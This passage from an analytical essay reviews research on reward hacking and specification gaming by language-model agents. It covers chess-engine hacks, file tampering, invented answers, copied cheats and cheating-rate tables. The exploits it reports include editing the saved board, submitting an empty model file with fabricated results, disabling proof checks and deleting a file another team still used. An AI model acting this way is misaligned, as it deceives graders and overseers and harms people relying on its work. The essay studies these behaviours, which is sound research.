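To check whether a more capable model might just absorb documents better, or defer more to any authority it reads about, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law against one another in pairs. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late copies sided with the grader more than the early ones did. Results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little between early and late copies. The increase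 in siding with the grader was clear on short programming tasks and on the broken-promise task, but weaker and less consistent on two of the other main sets.

They also tested models that others had trained to hack using reinforcement learning. Reversing the supposed preferences of the grader and another party changed how often the original 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS used a particular coding construction by 33 percentage points in the grader's favour. In the version trained to hack, the change was 86 points. The corresponding change for Kimi K2.5 was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to hack. Reward training that produced hacking also made both models more responsive to what they believed a grader wanted, though by very different amounts.

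This experiment supports the fourth premise better than any of the others. It also fits Turner's later view that language models begin reinforcement learning with a concept of reward that training can strengthen. It does not show whether the late o3 valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues' measure is not designed to distinguish the two.

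The task was also easier than finding a new route. The late copy chose between keeping a promise and breaking it, and it already had the tool it needed. The experiment therefore did not test what the copy would do if that route were blocked.

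## Language-model agents that find exploits within a single task

In the best-known experiment with the released version of o3, the model had to win at chess against an opponent it could not beat by ordinary play. It could succeed only by finding, within one attempt, another way to win that nobody had offered it.

A model's parameters stay fixed during such an attempt, so the policy does any searching that takes place. The model's notes and the results of its commands are added to its context, the text it reads before each step. Apart from chance, only changes in this text can make its later actions differ from its earlier ones.

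It is much harder to tell why the policy searches. Before any reward training, a language model learns from vast amounts of text, including accounts of people cheating at games, editing saved files and explaining how to pass tests. Further training usually teaches it to follow instructions. It might look for a way round an unbeatable opponent simply because the user asked for a win and its training text included ways round such obstacles. In that case, outcome rewards would have contributed little or nothing.

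### Chess against an unbeatable opponent

Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, had language models play chess against the engine Stockfish. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises the third version of the results, from August 2025. o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won by ordinary play. o1-preview, an older reasoning model, attempted a hack in about 44 of its 123 runs (36 percent).

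These totals don't show whether o3 tried to win fairly first. It would have no fair wins if it lost honestly and then turned to the files, or if it never played a serious move. But a fair attempt may not matter much, because o3 had surely read about Stockfish's strength and could rule out honest play without trying it.

A game against a weak opponent would be more informative. If o3 edited the files against Stockfish but not against the weak opponent, its choice of route would depend on which routes to winning were available. If it edited them in both games, the editing would look more like a habit.

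Every result in the study comes from a single task, but Palisade varied the prompt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't tamper with the board under the default prompt, but began to hack under one that emphasised the opponent's strength. Their parameters were the same both times, so a few words about the opponent were enough to change their behaviour. Perhaps the models concluded that honest play was hopeless and looked for something else, which would fit the search reading, or perhaps an ominous prompt suggested the kind of story in which someone cheats. Either way, these models hacked without the long reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Both had probably had some reward training on human ratings, though, so the results don't show what pretraining can do alone.

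Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked under the default prompt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Palisade had switched off 3.7's reasoning mode, so extra thinking during the game can't explain the difference. Training presumably does, but outcome rewards were only one of the things that changed between versions. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, also trained to reason, attempted no hacks, but an unusual number of their runs ended in technical failures, so they may not have got far enough to try. The judges who classified the runs disagreed about up to a quarter of them. That could hardly account for the gap between o3 and o1-preview, but it makes smaller differences unreliable.

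### What counts as the model's own ability

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a different chess test, which closely repeats an experiment by Dean Valentine. The prompt told GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, that the test measured "your ability to play chess". A win scored 1 point, and a draw or a loss scored nothing. Astra had a chess engine choose its moves in all 20 attempts, won 19 games and drew the other. It never mentioned the engine in its final output.

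Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition, which described this ability as what one can work out through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not forbid using the engine. Astra opened the definition before doing anything else, did not use the engine in any of five attempts, and lost every game.

Five games is a small sample, since a model that still used the engine 30 percent of the time would avoid it in all five about one time in six. But Hoang's further tests make the effect hard to doubt. Hoang tried 41 wordings three times each, then ran the five most promising ones ten more times each. With three brief definitions that mentioned reasoning, the model never used the engine in a combined 30 games. It used the engine in one game of ten when the wording replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", and in three of ten when the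 wording defined ability as "Your own knowledge".

Astra played without the engine and lost, even though the scoring rule was the same in all these games and the engine would have kept winning them. A policy looking for any route to the point had no obvious reason to give up the engine, unless it took the definition as a hint that someone would disqualify the game. So whatever Astra was pursuing in the first 20 games, a change in the task description was enough to stop it from taking the best available route.

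Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that the 20 wins and draws are weak evidence of knowing rule-breaking. This seems right, because someone who hires a programmer to test "your ability" to solve a problem would usually expect the programmer to use a computer. Astra's silence about the engine is harder to explain innocently, but a model that thought the engine was allowed might also have seen no reason to mention it.

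A commenter on Hoang's post objected that users can't try every phrasing and keep the one that works, and that they need to know in advance that the model will do what they meant. That is a good reason to worry about ambiguity in practice, but a misunderstanding still isn't evidence that the model was searching for loopholes.

A prompt also differs from a training reward because it can tell the model what the user wants, though sometimes ambiguously. The boat in DeepMind's gridworld received only a reward, so it had no way to learn that its designers wanted laps. If a clearer prompt changes a language model's behaviour, the earlier behaviour was partly due to how the model interpreted the ambiguous wording.

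Models sometimes exploit a task even when the prompt plainly forbids it, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that explicit bans reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent in tests of 22 models on security tasks. Ward also recounts how models under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside organisations' systems.

### How much the context can do

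*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured exploits in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a model had to complete several written tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task was empty. The grading program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Models often invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

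When the prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate was 7 percent. Apparently the models had invented answers largely because the instructions required one and offered no acceptable way to report a problem. Permission to give up had less effect in two programming settings where one of the tests expected a wrong result. Across those settings and the data task combined, it strongly reduced exploits by the OpenAI and xAI models, but not by the others.

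Forbidding the particular exploit also helped. In a simulated sales job, it almost entirely stopped models from recording invalid sales to reach a quota, but it had a much smaller effect in the programming settings.

An example in the context can instead increase cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. When agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, although these agents rarely did so alone. The agents received no training between the two conditions.

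Vaid also changed only the label on the teammate's cheat, which comes close to devaluing the food in the rat experiments. An agent aiming for acceptance should copy a cheat that worked and avoid one that a reviewer had caught. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when its label said "accepted", but most also copied it when the label said "rejected". So the label mattered somewhat, and much of the copying looks like plain imitation. (An agent might still have hoped that the same cheat would pass a second time.)

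Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no cheat. Applying the idea to a task with no example to copy is more flexible than repeating a particular trick, but again it took only a few lines of text.

### Exploits in the middle of a run

If agents turn to exploits because honest work fails, the exploits should come after some honest work. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, provide the best data on timing. They drew on more than 31,000 public runs of agent benchmarks and labelled 456 of them in detail, with three annotators reviewing each one. They found exploits in 314. (This does not mean that agents cheat in 69 percent of runs, since the labelled set is a selection and includes exploits that someone had deliberately elicited.)

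Zheng and colleagues found that agents began looking around their environment early in a run, but the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through and the median first success came 76% of the way through. By then the agents had usually done some legitimate work.

Agents switching routes after failing would produce this pattern, but so would much simpler processes. If agents can't exploit anything during the first fifth of a run, because they are still reading the task and finding the files, and their first attempts are spread evenly over the rest, the median first attempt would come 0.60 of the way through. Many exploits also require honest work first, since an agent can hardly tamper with a result before it has something to submit.

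Scaling by run length also biases the measure by making exploits that finish a task early look later than they were. An agent that cheats at step 30 and stops at step 40 gets a position of 0.75. If it had worked honestly until step 100, step 30 would have had a position of 0.30.

The annotators recorded what made each exploit possible, such as a trusted file that the agent could overwrite, but not whether an honest attempt had just failed. Their labels therefore can't be used to identify cases where an agent switched to an exploit after failing. Zheng and colleagues also say that they do not treat the recorded conditions as motives.

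Their count of runs with multiple exploits bears more directly on equifinality. In 80 of the 314 runs, the agent tried at least two independent exploits, and they counted repeated attempts through one channel only once. In one theorem-proving task, an agent edited stored build files, which had no effect on the result, and also switched off a check inside the proof it submitted, which earned full marks. A policy that was itself searching would try several routes to the same score while its parameters stayed fixed, but a model with a stock of familiar tricks could do the same.

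### Making the honest route harder

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) varied how hard tasks were to solve honestly. Thirteen models did tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution and came in a standard and a hard version, with the same shortcuts available in both. Every model took shortcuts more often on the hard versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took them on the standard versions, but did so 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the time on the hard ones.

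Thaman's explanation is that models turn to exploits once honest solutions become complicated enough. But successful honest runs were also longer on the hard versions, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, so models had more chances to find a shortcut. The last column below shows how often models would exploit if their chance of doing so at each call stayed the same.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Hard tasks, with the same chance per call |
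|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

Longer runs are enough to explain the whole increase for the three models that exploited most. The other models' exploit rates rose by more than longer runs would explain, as we would expect if difficulty itself pushed them towards shortcuts, but those rates are low and based on few exploits. The calculation is rough because it applies one pair of medians to every model.

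Thaman also closed shortcuts, for example by moving files with answers out of reach and checking each step more strictly. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. If every run that lost its shortcut had gone from success to failure, the success rate would have dropped by 5.7 points. This suggests that many of the models used exploits even though they could have done the work honestly. However, a hidden check determined success, and some exploits would have failed it anyway, so closing those shortcuts would not have lowered the success rate.

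This test blocked one route while the models' parameters were frozen, and the models still reached the goal about as often as before. But the remaining route was ordinary, honest work, which they had practised. In the chess experiment, the only remaining route was one the designers had not intended, so the models had less practice with it and were less certain to succeed.

### What reward training adds

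To test whether outcome rewards give models a tendency to exploit tasks, we would compare two models that differ only in reward training. The best-known attempt is Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and pretraining. V3 exploited the standard tasks in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5), a gap too large to be explained by chance.

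(The breakdown by type of task is harder to trust. Thaman describes at most 60 separately scored steps per type in the main test, so a single exploit would come to 1.7 percent, yet V3's listed rates run from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The direction is the same for all four types.)

The two models' training differed entirely after pretraining. V3 learned mainly from demonstrations, which would have shown it how a helpful assistant approaches a task, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to outcome rewards. The gap could therefore come from rewards that encouraged exploits, demonstrations that discouraged them, or both.

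The comparison lacks an exploit rate for the pretrained model that R1-Zero and V3 share. If that model exploited 0.5 percent of tasks, reward training would account for nearly all of R1-Zero's rate. If it exploited 12 percent, reward training would have added about 2 points, and V3's demonstrations would have removed more than 11. The rate would be hard to measure because a model fresh from pretraining might use tools too poorly for a fair test. Thaman accepts that the comparison is observational and reasonably treats it as strong evidence about whole training pipelines.

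In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the program that would check its submission and found that the program never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with invented results, and in its reasoning described this as prioritizing a valid submission when time was short. Such explanations accompanied 72 percent of exploits by models whose reasoning Thaman could read. At least on the surface, they show a policy working out during the attempt what the checker would accept. They don't show where it learned to do this, because its pretraining text also includes people reasoning about deadlines and careless examiners.

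Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made a closer comparison in one respect. They tested four pairs of models and report that developers trained the second model in each pair from the first, so the second began with what the first had learned. In every pair, the second model exploited tasks more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. For example, a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13 and 27 percent.

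V3 is also in one of these pairs, with DeepSeek-R1, which learned from both demonstrations and rewards. R1 used exploits 56 percent more often than V3, whereas R1-Zero's rate in Thaman's test was about 23 times V3's. The two studies use different tasks, so this is only weak evidence that R1-Zero's lack of demonstrations explains much of the gap between it and V3.

The OLMo pair showed the smallest increase, 32 percent, and is probably the most informative because its first model had already learned to imitate other models' reasoning, so the second did not gain a reasoning style from scratch. Even in this pair, however, the second stage of training combined reinforcement learning with another method that learns from preferred answers.

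On average, exploits rose by 301 percent in the programming settings and by 43 percent in the others. Programming was part of the reward training, so the models may have carried over exploits that training had rewarded, or they may have become better programmers. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them, so part of the overall increase may reflect competence rather than a greater tendency to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of exploits carried over from training from the effect of the reasoning style that training produces.

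That is a version of the earlier dispute over whether reward training creates new abilities, but it also concerns inclinations. Inventing a summary or editing a text file takes little skill, and most of these models could presumably have done it before reward training if asked. Why they do it unasked still needs explaining. The policies that Beigi and colleagues trained likewise differed in how often they used exploits they could recognise.

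If an agent found its exploits by deliberate search during the attempt, more reasoning should produce more of them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning for six models, and all six exploited more at the high setting than at the low one, though the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploits. The two Claude models exploited at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Models therefore find at least some exploits readily, without a visible search.

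### The range among current models

By December 2026, cheating rates varied greatly among frontier models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

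| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All of these developers presumably train their models extensively on outcome rewards, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and three models from one developer range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Outcome rewards alone therefore do not determine how much a model cheats, and any general claim that they produce cheating agents has to account for the other differences between these models.

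Cheating rates may differ partly because some training tasks have more loopholes than others. Developers whose graders accept fewer cheats should get models that cheat less. Developers can also train a finished model to stop cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate could therefore mean that outcome rewards never encouraged it to cheat, or that they strongly encouraged it and OpenAI later removed the tendency. The tracker can't distinguish the two because it tests finished products. For the same reason, Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate does not show that outcome rewards caused its cheating.

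Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than specification gaming. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the definition includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using. That may be carelessness more than a search for a loophole.

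Other tests produced worse results for the same developers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's security tests tried to cheat, with a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These were older models on different tasks, so the figures don't contradict Gray Swan's, but they make it risky to treat any one rate as a fixed property of a developer's models.

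The chess test is an extreme example. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in all 20 of Hoang's first games. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8 percent of runs across Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, so it can't have cheated in more than a fifth of the runs in any one scenario. Either the newer version cheats less, or none of those scenarios prompts cheating as strongly as a chess game in which an engine is available and "your ability" is undefined.
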